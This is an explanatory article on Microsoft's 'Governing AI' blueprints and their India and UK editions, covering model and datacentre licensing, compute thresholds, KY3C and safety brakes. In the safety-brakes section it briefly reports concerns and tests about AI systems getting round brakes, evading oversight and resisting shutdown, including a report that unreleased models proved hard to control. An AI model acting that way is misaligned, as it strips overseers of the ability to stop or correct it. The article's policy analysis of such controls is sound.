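# Microsoft's "Governing AI" Blueprints for India and the UK

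## What did Microsoft propose in 2023, and which documents carried the proposals?

"Governing AI" is the title of a series of policy papers in which Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, proposed rules for artificial intelligence. The series began in May 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI, a developer in which Microsoft had invested heavily, released its GPT-4 model. Microsoft asked governments to license the most capable AI models and the datacentres that run them, and to require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. It then reworked the text for particular audiences, so that the proposals exist in four versions:

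- 25 May 2023: the global blueprint, Brad Smith's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). Smith is Microsoft's vice chair and president.
- 29 June 2023: the European chapter, Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), which adapts the blueprint to the European Union.
- August 2023: the India edition, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India*, with a foreword by Smith.
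- February 2024: the UK edition, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK*, with a foreword by Clare Barclay, then chief executive of Microsoft UK. The date is the month under which Microsoft's UK site lists it, although people often group it with the 2023 papers.

The India and UK editions are both based on the global blueprint, with changes in wording. The UK edition also repeats much of the European chapter.

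Smith presented the global blueprint at an event in Washington, which GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* covered the same day. The blueprint made five recommendations to governments. The first was to build on existing AI safety frameworks, above all the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second was to require safety brakes. The third, which covers licensing, was to base the law on the technical structure of AI. The fourth was to promote transparency and give academics and non-profits access to AI, and the fifth was to form partnerships with companies to deal with the problems AI brings.

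The blueprint was partly a response to the White House, which had recently asked AI companies for safety commitments. It therefore includes promises from Microsoft as well as requests to governments. The promises include an annual transparency report and independent "red teams" to attack high-risk systems before release. Microsoft could keep these promises on its own, but licensing and compulsory safety brakes would require new laws.

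### Licensing

Smith began his case for licensing by describing generative AI as a five-layer technology stack, the term software firms use for a set of layers in which each depends on those beneath it. The bottom layer is the datacentre, with its clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The layers above it are, in order, software that speeds up the work, the trained model, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model, and the application that a person uses.

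GPT-4 is an example of a product that spans these layers. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed it on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, which Microsoft had built for them with more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft then ran the finished model on its Azure cloud in several countries, and people used it through ChatGPT, Bing Chat or their own software. Running the model also required large datacentres, but not the highly specialised kind that OpenAI had needed to create it.

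Smith wanted the law to give organisations different duties because they control different layers. He singled out the application, model and datacentre layers.

Existing law would mostly govern AI applications. For example, a bank that may not refuse a mortgage because of an applicant's race may not use AI to do so either. Sectoral regulators, which each oversee a single field such as medicines or aviation, would apply their own rules to AI, and Smith thought they would need more money and more AI experts to do it. He put these duties at the top of the stack partly because often nobody can test how a system affects particular groups of people until someone has built it into a particular service.

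Smith did not think existing law was enough for the layer below. He wrote of "highly capable" models, meaning the few at or near the frontier. Developers could not always predict what a larger model could do, and Microsoft had sometimes found a model's limits only by releasing it to users under controls. American developers had set the existing safety standards for themselves, and other developers might be careless or hostile. A week before the blueprint appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime. Smith endorsed the request and called for a new regulator to run the regime.

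Under that regime, a company could develop or deploy a highly capable model only with the regulator's permission. The developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model's risks, looking in particular for dangerous capabilities and for breakthroughs that nobody yet understood. Its own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints. The terms of release would depend on the assessed risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. Monitoring would continue after release to confirm that the guardrails worked and that people still had control of the model.

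Smith also wanted the licence to require developers and the regulator to keep each other informed about anything that affected safety, and to give countries a basis for cooperation. Cooperation mattered because a licence that bound developers in one country would do little about a copy of a model in another. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model, and sending them across a border was, in his words, "currently trivial".

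He proposed no penalties and did not say how much remaining risk should lead the regulator to refuse a licence. He relied on the next layer down, the datacentre, for enforcement.

Few facilities could offer the huge computing power, specialised chips and sophisticated engineering that highly capable models needed. Smith therefore saw the datacentre as a point at which to control such models, and he compared its operator to a telecommunications network, which also needs a licence in many countries. To qualify for a licence, an operator would have to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Smith was inconsistent about which datacentres he meant. One passage covers those that companies use for "testing or deployment", while his chart of the regime also covers training. The wider reading fits his purpose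 better, since the regulator would want to know about a large training run before it began.

The operator of a licensed AI datacentre would have continuing duties. It would protect the models from theft and attack, and exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator. It might report any use of computing power large enough to suggest that a customer was training a frontier model, and could check that the customer held the right licence. It would help enforce export controls on chips and models. The operator would also have to be able to stop any AI that controlled critical infrastructure.

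Some of these duties come from banking. To hinder money laundering, banks must "know their customer" by verifying each client's identity, drawing up a risk profile and watching for suspicious transactions. Microsoft proposed extending this rule to AI as KY3C, short for "know your cloud, customers and content".

"Know your cloud" applies to the developer of a powerful model, who would have to use a licensed datacentre. The developer could choose among several suppliers or build its own facility to the same standard. "Know your customers" applies to whichever company deals with the customer directly, whether it developed the model, built the application or runs the cloud. It would have to know who was using the model, at least for sensitive purposes. "Know your content" is mainly a right of the public to be told, by a label or other mark, when AI has made or altered a video or a recording.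 Smith conceded that the customer rule needed more work, especially on who should collect and keep the data.

Microsoft had an interest in the licensing proposals because it would have needed datacentre licences itself. It also offered to help governments decide which models to cover and what to require of them. The offer made sense, since few people outside the leading companies knew the models well, but it would also have let Microsoft help draft terms it would have to meet. That is relevant to the objection that licensing favours large firms.

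A month later, in the European chapter, Smith wrote about licensing less directly. In the global blueprint he had called for "new regulations and licensing" of models and for a new government agency. The matching passage of the European chapter mentions only "new regulations" and no agency. Smith may have wanted to align his proposals with the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating and which had its own regulatory structure, though that is an inference from the wording.

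He returned to the idea later in the same chapter, proposing that the G7 adopt a voluntary code with licensing and safety brakes among its main elements. Signatories would write those elements into their national systems. He also wanted countries to recognise one another's safety certificates, as they do for aircraft.

### Which models would need a licence?

A licensing regime needs a criterion for which models it covers, and Smith could offer only a provisional one. The simplest option was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a datacentre operator can see roughly how much a customer is using. Smith called it a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last, because better algorithms would achieve the same performance with fewer operations.

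He ultimately wanted a boundary based on capabilities in areas that matter for safety and security. This would last longer but was much harder to define, and the research to support it had barely begun. So he proposed starting with compute and moving to capabilities "in short order".

He named no figure, but President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI can be used to test how well such a threshold holds up over time. It required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. A regulator using that threshold would have had no say over most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers.

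Algorithmic progress, the cause Smith had named, has been fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, a result that had once taken 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or roughly 4.6 × 10²³. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to follow the trend, but it would then also require licences from less efficient developers who had used just as many operations on weaker models.

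The same trend affects the datacentre licence, which is a good control point only as long as frontier models need rare facilities. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, took Anthropic's figures as bad news for most plans that depend on monitoring compute, because dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small for anyone to watch. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a compute threshold might still cover the most powerful models, which were the ones that worried Microsoft, but it would miss many just below them.

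Smith was right that compute is a weak measure of ability, but the replacement he expected "in short order" is still under discussion. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of ability than a count of operations, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan saw several drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit.

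### Safety brakes

The other proposal is for safety brakes built into AI systems that control critical infrastructure, which would detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system. The name comes from the lift brake that the American inventor Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854. He cut the lift's cable in front of a crowd, and the brake stopped the car from falling. Smith took this to show that people will accept a dangerous machine once it has a reliable means of stopping.

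Governments would start by defining the class of high-risk systems that need one. The United States counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, energy and the emergency services among them, but much of the AI in those sectors does nothing dangerous. An electricity company's customer service agent is one example. As a starting point for discussion, Smith suggested four criteria. The system should:

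- take decisions or actions that affect large networks;
- handle physical inputs or outputs;
- work with full or partial autonomy;
- carry a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether to people, the economy or the environment.

Developers of such systems would then have to build in brakes from the start, at more than one level of the design. After that, operators would have to test the system and keep monitoring it. Smith wanted them to test it in the setting where it would be used, because reviewing the underlying model alone would not be enough. He said it should be "provable" that humans can remain in control at all times, but gave no method of proof.

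The last step would require a designated system to run only on licensed AI infrastructure, whose operator would have a separate way to intervene if the brake in the application failed. Smith added that the operator need not be a large cloud company such as Microsoft, because a water or electricity company could build its own facility and apply for the licence.

Smith mentioned electricity grids but did not work through a case, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a grid company uses an AI system that forecasts demand every few minutes and sends each power station an order for how much to generate. The system meets all four criteria because its orders affect a whole network, drive physical machinery, take effect without a person's approval and could black out a region. The government therefore designates it, and the developer adds a monitor that checks each order against the safe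 limits of the lines and generators.

One evening the system orders a large plant to shut down while demand is rising. The monitor blocks the order, disconnects the AI and hands control to human dispatchers, who have practised the handover in the company's regular tests. If the monitor fails too, staff at the licensed datacentre can cut the link between the AI and the grid.

Unlike a lift, which is safe when it stands still, a grid must match supply to demand from one second to the next, so switching off the AI is safe only if someone or something else can take over at once. Smith wrote very little about what should run the infrastructure afterwards, though he discussed detecting trouble and disengaging at some length. His example of an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment, which warns the pilots and leaves the decisions to them, suits a grid better than the lift does.

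Smith himself raised a more serious objection, that an AI system more capable than people might predict how its operators would respond and get round the brake. In reply, he cited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group that had tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The center had concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things. Smith accepted that research and testing would have to continue as models improved, and he gave this as a reason to regulate the frontier models themselves.

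This is a rather narrow defence of safety brakes. It shows that a brake could have worked on the systems of early 2023, which lacked the ability to defeat one, but it gives no reason to think a brake would hold against a system that had that ability. The licensing regime would therefore have to identify such a system and keep it away from the grid. The reassurance that Smith took from the 2023 tests no longer extends to frontier models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that, according to people familiar with the companies' internal debates, their most advanced unreleased models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

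## What did the India edition keep, and what did it change?

Microsoft released the India edition on 24 August 2023, while Smith was visiting the country. Part 1 contains the proposals to government, and the other parts describe how Microsoft governs its own AI and give examples of AI in use in India. Part 1 keeps the licensing and safety-brake proposals from the global blueprint, released three months earlier, mostly in the same words.

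Smith again endorsed Sam Altman's call for a licensing regime and supported a new regulator to run it. The conditions for a licence are unchanged for both models and datacentres, and datacentre operators might still have to comply with export controls. One of the few edits to these passages changes the enforcement of "such a regime" to the enforcement of "these frameworks", which sounds milder, though the next paragraph still refers to a licensing regime.

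Some of the unchanged wording is unclear in an Indian paper. Altman had made his request to the US Congress, so when Smith endorsed "that call" he did not make clear whether India should have its own regulator. He also did not say whose export controls a datacentre operator would have to obey. American companies design most of the advanced chips that such a datacentre needs, and US rules govern their export. An Indian regulator that made compliance with export controls a condition of its licence could therefore end up enforcing American law.

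Microsoft made licensing much less prominent in the Indian foreword. Smith's foreword to the global blueprint summarises all five recommendations, including licensing and a new government agency. The Indian foreword reduces them to five headings and never mentions licences. Smith's blog post of 23 August, *India's AI Opportunity*, reproduces the Indian foreword, so someone who read only the post would not have known that Microsoft wanted governments to license AI models. Journalists who opened the full paper did notice, and The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, described the licensed models and datacentres near the top of its report.

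Cutting the summary also changed the KY3C proposal, perhaps by accident. The foreword to the global edition gave the duty to know the customer to whichever company dealt with that customer directly, while the main text gave it to the cloud operator. The India edition keeps only the main text's version, so the duty falls on the cloud operator alone, though Smith still regarded the details as unsettled.

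### Replacing the American references

Most of the other changes to the shared text remove American references. Microsoft replaced some with Indian equivalents and made others general or dropped them.

| Subject | Global blueprint | India edition |
|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator that needs AI experts | Food and Drug Administration | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) |
| Aviation regulator that needs AI experts | Federal Aviation Administration | Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) |
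| Government purchasing of AI | A US executive order | A suggestion to governments in general |
| Who set the existing safety standards | "U.S. developers" | "the developers" |
| Source of existing legal protections | US Constitution and Bill of Rights | India's "wide variety of laws" |
| Example of old law applied to AI | Discrimination in mortgage lending | None |
| Who identifies critical infrastructure | Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency | None |

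Replacing the American regulators with Indian ones doesn't change the argument, since the Indian agencies would need AI experts for the same reasons. The purchasing proposal, however, became much weaker. For the United States, Smith had wanted an executive order requiring suppliers of AI for critical decisions to declare that they followed the NIST framework. A new office would set the minimum standard and advise government buyers. In the European chapter, he had suggested the stricter requirement that outside auditors certify suppliers of high-risk systems. In the India edition, he wrote only that governments "could explore" putting such standards into their purchasing rules. He didn't ask for declarations or audits, or name an Indian authority that might act on the idea.

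The missing mortgage example is a pity, because Indian officials would have recognised the problem. A month earlier, TRAI, the country's telecom regulator, had warned in its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) that data on creditworthiness can reflect caste, as well as race, gender and income, and so produce unfair decisions.

Microsoft has not explained its edits, so the reasons are guesswork. It may have dropped "U.S." before "developers" as a courtesy to a government that would not want to depend on the self-restraint of American firms, or simply as part of a general tidying. Some of the editing was hasty. The India edition still refers to Microsoft's facilities in Iowa as "described above", although the editors deleted the earlier mention.

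### Who would decide what counts as critical infrastructure?

The India edition keeps the safety-brake section's four steps for governments, its criteria for high-risk systems, and its reply to the objection that a capable AI might get round its brake. Microsoft made one substantial change, cutting a paragraph about the first step, in which the government defines which systems need brakes, without adding an Indian equivalent. In that paragraph of the global blueprint, Microsoft had explained where the US government would start, naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, who identifies critical infrastructure together with other agencies, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the source of the list of 16 sectors.

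India did have something comparable. Section 70 of its Information Technology Act, 2000 allows the government to declare a computer system "protected" if it affects critical information infrastructure, which the Act defines as computer resources whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety. Section 70A provides for a national agency to protect this infrastructure. Since 2014 that agency has been the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC).

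The NCIIPC would have been the obvious body to mention, but the Indian provisions are mainly about protecting computers from attack, whereas Microsoft's safety brake is for an AI system that the operator installed deliberately and that goes wrong with no attacker involved. The government might well have needed new powers to make developers build brakes in or operators test them. It would also have had to involve the states, which own many of India's electricity companies. The India edition leaves out these questions as well as the name of an agency, so it describes in detail what a brake should do without explaining who in India could require one.

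### Indian policies and the missing link to licensing

Microsoft did add material about India elsewhere in Part 1. In the section on safety frameworks, Smith cited the national AI strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. He listed three of the difficulties it identified: a shortage of skilled people, too little investment in research, and the need for better rules on data. These are largely obstacles to adopting AI and have little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

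Smith also wrote that the strategy built on the OECD's AI principles, but NITI Aayog published the strategy in June 2018 and the OECD didn't adopt its principles until May 2019. He may have been thinking of NITI Aayog's later work on responsible AI, which the same passage links to. According to TRAI, that work, from 2021, recommended regulation in proportion to the likely harm, with self-regulation where the risk was low and an advisory council to help sectoral regulators. This is close to what Microsoft wanted for applications, but it doesn't amount to a case for licensing models.

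The discussion of existing law covers the Digital India Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Smith described the Digital India Act as an attempt at an integrated framework for AI, with the strictest requirements for the riskiest systems. At that point the government had published an outline but no bill. Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act that same month. It regulates how organisations handle personal data, including data that AI developers use, and Smith expected it to influence how companies built AI.

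Neither law would have set up a licensing regime, and Smith did not suggest amending either to do so. The passages on licensing models and datacentres mention no Indian law, ministry or regulator. The Indian material appears only where Microsoft was asking for least, in the parts of the paper on better use of existing law, voluntary standards and partnerships. One of those partnerships was with NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, whose voluntary guidelines for generative AI Microsoft had supported.

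The section on research has a similar mismatch. Smith supported a proposed American facility that would give academics computing power, and hoped it would open to researchers abroad. He cited a draft data policy as evidence of similar interest in India. That policy aimed to build a large repository of Indian datasets, which would have been useful but would not have solved the problem he had just described, the cost of computing.

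### Mutual recognition

The most important addition to the foreword is Smith's call for a multilateral framework under which an AI system certified as safe in one country could also qualify as safe in another. He compared this to the common standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, which let an aeroplane fly "from Delhi to New York" without refitting.

The passage comes almost word for word from the European chapter, where the aeroplane in the example flew from Brussels. The Indian version keeps the aeroplane but omits the proposed voluntary code to which Smith had tied the idea in the European chapter. That code would build on the OECD's principles, let developers attest that their systems met internationally agreed standards, and only then provide for recognition across borders.

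The aviation system depends on those missing steps. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's certificate of airworthiness only if the rules it was issued under meet or exceed the international minimum. AI had no such minimum in August 2023, so a country that promised to accept foreign certificates would have been accepting whatever standard the other country had chosen.

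The idea clearly suited Microsoft, which sells the same services in many countries and would rather pass one assessment than dozens. India might have gained too, because its developers could have sold abroad more easily and its regulator could have relied on tests of foreign models that it lacked the staff to repeat.

How safe this would be depends on what the certificate covers. If testers in one country find that a model can help someone build a weapon, the finding is just as relevant in India. Applications are different because, as Smith had argued, their effects depend on the setting. A lending tool that treats American applicants fairly may discriminate by caste in India, and a filter that works in English may fail in Tamil. Recognition therefore suits licensing models much better than approving applications. Smith did not draw this distinction in the foreword, though in a sentence new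 to the India edition he acknowledged that Microsoft deploys AI in "cultural and socioeconomic contexts" different from its own.

He thought India was well placed to promote international rules because it held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies and chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. He also mentioned the Quad, which links India with Australia, Japan and the United States, and predicted that many countries would look to India's example on AI regulation.

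### The Indian debate in mid-2023

India had not yet decided whether to set such an example. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. Around the same time, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published an outline of the Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". Smith cited the outline's plan but not the statement to Parliament, so his readers saw only the more favourable evidence.

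He also left out the strongest official call for regulation. In 2019 the telecoms department had asked the telecoms regulator, TRAI, how AI could improve networks, and TRAI concluded that rules for telecoms alone would not make sense. On 20 July 2023, five weeks before the India edition came out, it recommended a framework for every sector and urged the government to "immediately" establish an independent statutory authority, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. TRAI proposed doing the new authority's work itself, to avoid a confusing number of regulators.

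The government was free to ignore this recommendation, but it shows that an Indian regulator already wanted binding rules. TRAI's rules would have worked differently from Microsoft's, classifying uses of AI by risk and imposing legal obligations on high-risk uses that directly affect people. In an illustrative table, TRAI classed systems dealing with public health as high-risk, subject to all its principles of responsible AI, and chatbots as low-risk, subject only to the principle of transparency and explainability.

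Under Microsoft's proposal, a highly capable model would need a licence even if its developer offered it only as a chatbot, because the same model could have many other uses. TRAI had no separate category for such models, although it quoted the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The two approaches could have complemented each other, with Microsoft's regime covering the model and TRAI's covering its uses, and the India edition would have been a good place to argue this.

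Smith's public remarks during the visit were more general than the paper. On the day of its release, he talked about skills and responsible AI at a US-India Strategic Partnership Forum event, according to Udayavani's *India needs to export talents skilled in AI* (2023). A few days later he told the news agency PTI that AI needed national and international laws. In the interview, published as Udayavani's *Not possible to slow tech pace, answer is in safeguards* (2023), he rejected asking developers to slow down and wanted those responsible for laws and safeguards to move faster. The published version contains nothing about licences.

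He was warmer about the data protection act India had just passed, calling it "a good law" in the PTI interview and "a positive development" in one with Shinde of the newspaper *Business Standard*. He particularly liked its use of the term "data fiduciary" for an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data.

The licensing proposal found some support in India. In November 2023 the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, held a roundtable on AI governance with 25 participants. Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft was one of the six lead speakers. The event's report, *AI Governance in India* (Sharma, 2023), recommended an agency to license AI technology and service providers and said that all AI developers should use licensed providers. It also suggested that a strict version of KY3C could reduce some risks. It cited the ministry's existing system for approving cloud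 providers as a precedent. Microsoft had not used this Indian parallel to the datacentre licence in its own paper.

A Microsoft representative led part of the discussion, so this was hardly an independent endorsement. The recommendation would also license every provider, whereas Microsoft's would have spared all but a few models, and it is hard to reconcile with other advice in the same report. Sharma thought that India might not need new laws and should avoid burdening developers with little money, but licensing every provider would probably require new laws and risk burdening those developers. The report did not criticise the India edition directly, but it warned that too much harmonisation of AI standards could lead countries to overlook local conditions, including the forms that bias takes in India. That warning applies to Smith's appeal for mutual recognition.

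## What did the UK edition keep, and what did it change?

The UK edition is harder to date than the India edition. Microsoft (2024) lists it under February on its UK news site. Microsoft's launch post, which opens with "Today we launch", mentions the AI safety summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. The paper refers to the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up around the same time to test advanced models, and its pages on elections use "this year" to mean 2024. Yet one sentence about international standards mentions the "upcoming Global AI Summit".

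Microsoft probably drafted the text before the summit and missed that sentence when updating it. The European chapter doesn't mention a British summit, so somebody must have added the reference between the end of June 2023 and the start of November. Two pages earlier, Smith applauds the government for holding the summit. No earlier release has come to light, so February 2024 remains the best estimate of the publication date.

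The proposals come near the end of the 60-page paper. They follow an introduction to AI, examples of its use (such as planning radiotherapy in Cambridge and counting puffins on the Isle of May), and an account of how Microsoft governs its own AI. Smith's chapter on governance is 11 pages long, including two about elections.

### A chapter adapted from the European one

Smith kept the order of the European chapter and most of its sentences. The clearest sign is a pull quote, an extract in large type beside the main text, in which Microsoft promises to test all its AI systems before release "[e]ven before the AI Act is implemented". The AI Act is an EU law, and Britain had left the EU. The main text never mentions the Act, because Microsoft had cut the passage the quotation came from.

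| Subject | European chapter | UK edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main government policy | The EU's AI Act | The UK's AI white paper |
| What an early start makes possible | "an effective legal framework" | "an effective governance framework" |
| Government purchasing | Outside audits for suppliers of high-risk systems | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | The AI Act will require them | Microsoft sees "benefit in requiring" them |
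| Who should lead research on evaluating AI | The EU, with the US | The UK, with the US and the EU |

The change from "legal" to "governance" suited Britain, where the government preferred to rely on existing law, but Microsoft wasn't consistent. In the European chapter, Smith wanted countries to act before "the AI Act and other formal regulations" came into force. The UK edition refers instead to "the formal AI regulations", although the British government had not proposed any.

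### Where licensing appears

Clare Barclay's foreword, like the Indian one, does not mention licences. They first appear on page 43, in a table of Microsoft's commitments, where the company promises to support "a licensing regime for highly capable models". The list accompanies the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and also includes work with the US National Science Foundation. Microsoft does not say in the list whether Britain should have a licensing regime.

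In the governance chapter, Smith wrote of "obligations" for powerful models and "new regulations for these models themselves", both phrases from the European chapter. He introduced a system of permits mildly, writing that "attention is required" at the model and datacentre layers.

The diagram beside this text shows much stricter requirements than the text does. Microsoft reproduced it from the global blueprint, so it still includes the full licensing regime, with one licence for deploying a powerful model for "permitted uses" and another for the datacentre.

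The UK edition did little to explain the diagram. Smith left out the detailed licence conditions, such as giving notice of large training runs, and the discussion of whether to set the threshold by compute or capabilities. He wrote that the rules should cover "a defined class" of models but didn't define it. The UK edition also dropped most of KY3C's legal content. In an earlier chapter, Antony Cook, who leads a team of Microsoft's lawyers, presented KY3C as something the company wanted to apply with its customers through a support programme. Neither he nor Smith explained which company would have to know the customer.

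The UK edition proposes no new British regulator. In the pages on its own practices, Microsoft supports the AI Safety Institute, which tested models but had no power to license them. Smith welcomed the government's plan to rely on sectoral regulators for applications. He did not repeat his earlier point that such regulators would need more money and more AI experts, and he named none, whereas the India edition had named two.

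The UK edition's most direct request for licensing is Smith's proposal, kept from the European chapter, for a voluntary G7 code whose signatories would adopt licensing and safety brakes. Britain belongs to the G7, so if it signed the code, it would have accepted a licensing regime that Smith hadn't asked it to adopt on its own. The UK edition also keeps the provisions on international standards and mutual recognition that the India edition had separated from the code.

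This proposal was out of date by February 2024, because the G7 had published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. The code covers matters such as risk assessment, security and labelling, but not licensing. Smith mentioned the process that produced the code, but not the code itself. He also suggested that high-risk systems "could require additional international regulatory agencies", which are the only new regulators in the paper.

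### What Microsoft asked for in London

Microsoft's representatives openly asked for licences in London throughout 2023, which suggests that the milder wording was not a retreat from licensing. On 6 June, 12 days after the global blueprint came out, Smith gave a keynote speech at a conference held by techUK, the British technology trade association. Microsoft was the headline sponsor, according to techUK's *Tech Policy Leadership Conference 2023* (2023).

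*'Eyes wide open'*, Microsoft's own account of the speech, quotes Smith as saying that "in Microsoft's view, there should be a licence". City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* has him sounding less certain, saying that a powerful model would "probably" need to pass a safety review and "probably should get a licence", much like an aeroplane or a bus. Both accounts include his call for an authority to grant the licences. The UK edition does not include that call. Computer Weekly's *Government and industry figures meet to discuss AI regulation* reported that he also wanted datacentres to meet safety and security standards, especially where they served critical infrastructure.

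Smith also met the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, that week while seeking approval for Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, which Britain's competition regulator had blocked in April. He returned to licensing later in June at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. City AM's *'Get the companies under control!'* reported his argument that licensing was necessary both nationally and internationally.

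Owen Larter, a Microsoft director of public policy, made the same request to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November. According to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), he wanted licences for frontier models and for the operators of the datacentres that train and run them. Developers would have to test their models thoroughly, protect them from theft and share information with governments. He limited the regime to models "beyond the capabilities of today's models". That was narrower than the global blueprint, in which Smith had used GPT-4 as an example of a highly capable model.

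Rob Sherman of Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, objected at the same hearing. He thought only large companies could manage a system of advance approval, so licensing would limit competition. Lucy Powell, then Labour's digital spokesperson, had raised the same worry at the techUK conference, though she favoured licences.

Sherman preferred a system closer to financial auditing. Developers would assess their models against agreed standards before release and keep a record that a regulator could inspect afterwards. This would cost a small developer less, but a regulator might find a serious fault only after release. That would be too late for a model like Llama, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

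Smith published the softer-worded European chapter about three weeks after the techUK speech. Larter was still asking for licences about three months before the UK edition appeared. Microsoft therefore seems to have reused the softer wording in the UK edition without changing its policy.

### Safety brakes in four paragraphs

Smith cut the safety-brake proposal from about three pages in the main text of the global blueprint to four paragraphs in the UK edition. The UK edition still outlines the four steps, including new legislation and the use of licensed AI datacentres. It omits the criteria for identifying a high-risk system, the detailed engineering requirements, and Smith's reply to the objection that a capable AI might get round its brake. The European chapter gave lifts, school buses and high-speed trains as examples of machines with brakes, but the UK edition mentions only the buses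 and trains.

The shorter text also obscures what the licensed datacentre is for. In his foreword to the global blueprint, Smith explained that the datacentre could apply the brakes itself, keeping people in control. The European and UK versions say it would "provide a second layer of protection and ensure security", which a reader could easily take to mean protection from hackers.

The UK edition makes operators responsible for building the safety brakes. The main text of the global blueprint had assigned this duty to developers, but Smith had written "operators" in the foreword, and he kept that word in the European chapter and then in the UK edition. The inconsistency therefore predates the UK edition, and the wording was probably not a decision about Britain.

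In the European chapter, Smith noted that developers of high-risk systems in Europe would become responsible for ensuring that the necessary safety measures were in place. Microsoft cut that remark from the UK edition, and Britain had no AI Act to impose such a duty.

Suppose a British grid company buys its AI from a specialist developer. Under the UK wording, the grid company would have to build a brake into software it did not write and might not be able to inspect. It could require one by contract, but a small company might have little bargaining power over a large developer. Smith argued in the next part of the chapter that duties should go to those closest to the decisions on design, deployment and use. By that reasoning, the developer should build the brake and the operator should test it, as the main text of the global blueprint had proposed.

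### How the proposals fitted British policy

The government had set out its policy in a March 2023 white paper. The paper listed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, which the government expected existing regulators to apply within their own fields. Industry speakers at the techUK conference generally welcomed the paper, while Powell called it a "damp squib" and complained that regulators were scrambling to build capacity without clear direction.

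The government published its response to the consultation on 6 February 2024, the same month the UK edition came out. In *What is in store for UK AI*, a commentary for the law firm Allen & Overy, Keeling and Finlayson-Brown (2024) found few surprises in the response. Ministers still proposed no general AI law, and wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules that apply to all AI technologies". They committed £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools, asked some of them to report on their AI strategies by 30 April, and promised to look for gaps in their powers.

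Compulsory safety brakes did not fit easily into this plan. To require one, Ofgem, the energy regulator, would have had to find the authority in its existing powers or persuade ministers that there was a gap. The new legislation that Smith wanted could have resolved this, but he called the white paper's approach "a durable foundation" and did not mention that his own proposal went further.

The government had moved much closer to Microsoft's position on the most capable models. As Keeling and Finlayson-Brown explain, ministers worried that regulators usually enforce their rules at the level of the organisation using AI, which may not be well placed to understand or reduce the risks of the underlying model. Smith had given similar reasons for regulating models separately from applications. Ministers also thought that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and that any binding rules should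 apply to a small group of developers, chosen by the compute and capabilities of their systems. The possible measures included "pre-market permits or model licensing".

Licensing was only an option, and ministers wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. But they had raised it in an official document just as Microsoft published a paper that barely discussed it. The UK edition cites the white paper but not the response, perhaps because Microsoft had finished the text by 6 February. The response also announced a scheme of minimum standards for companies that sell AI, intended mainly for government purchasing. Microsoft had removed that subject when it adapted the European chapter.

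### The £2.5 billion investment

The UK edition also promotes Microsoft's plan to spend £2.5 billion over three years on datacentres in Britain, its largest investment in the country. The plan would bring more than 20,000 advanced GPUs to the UK by 2026, at sites in London, Wales and possibly northern England. Microsoft promised to train a million people to work with AI and to give British researchers priority access to some of the GPUs.

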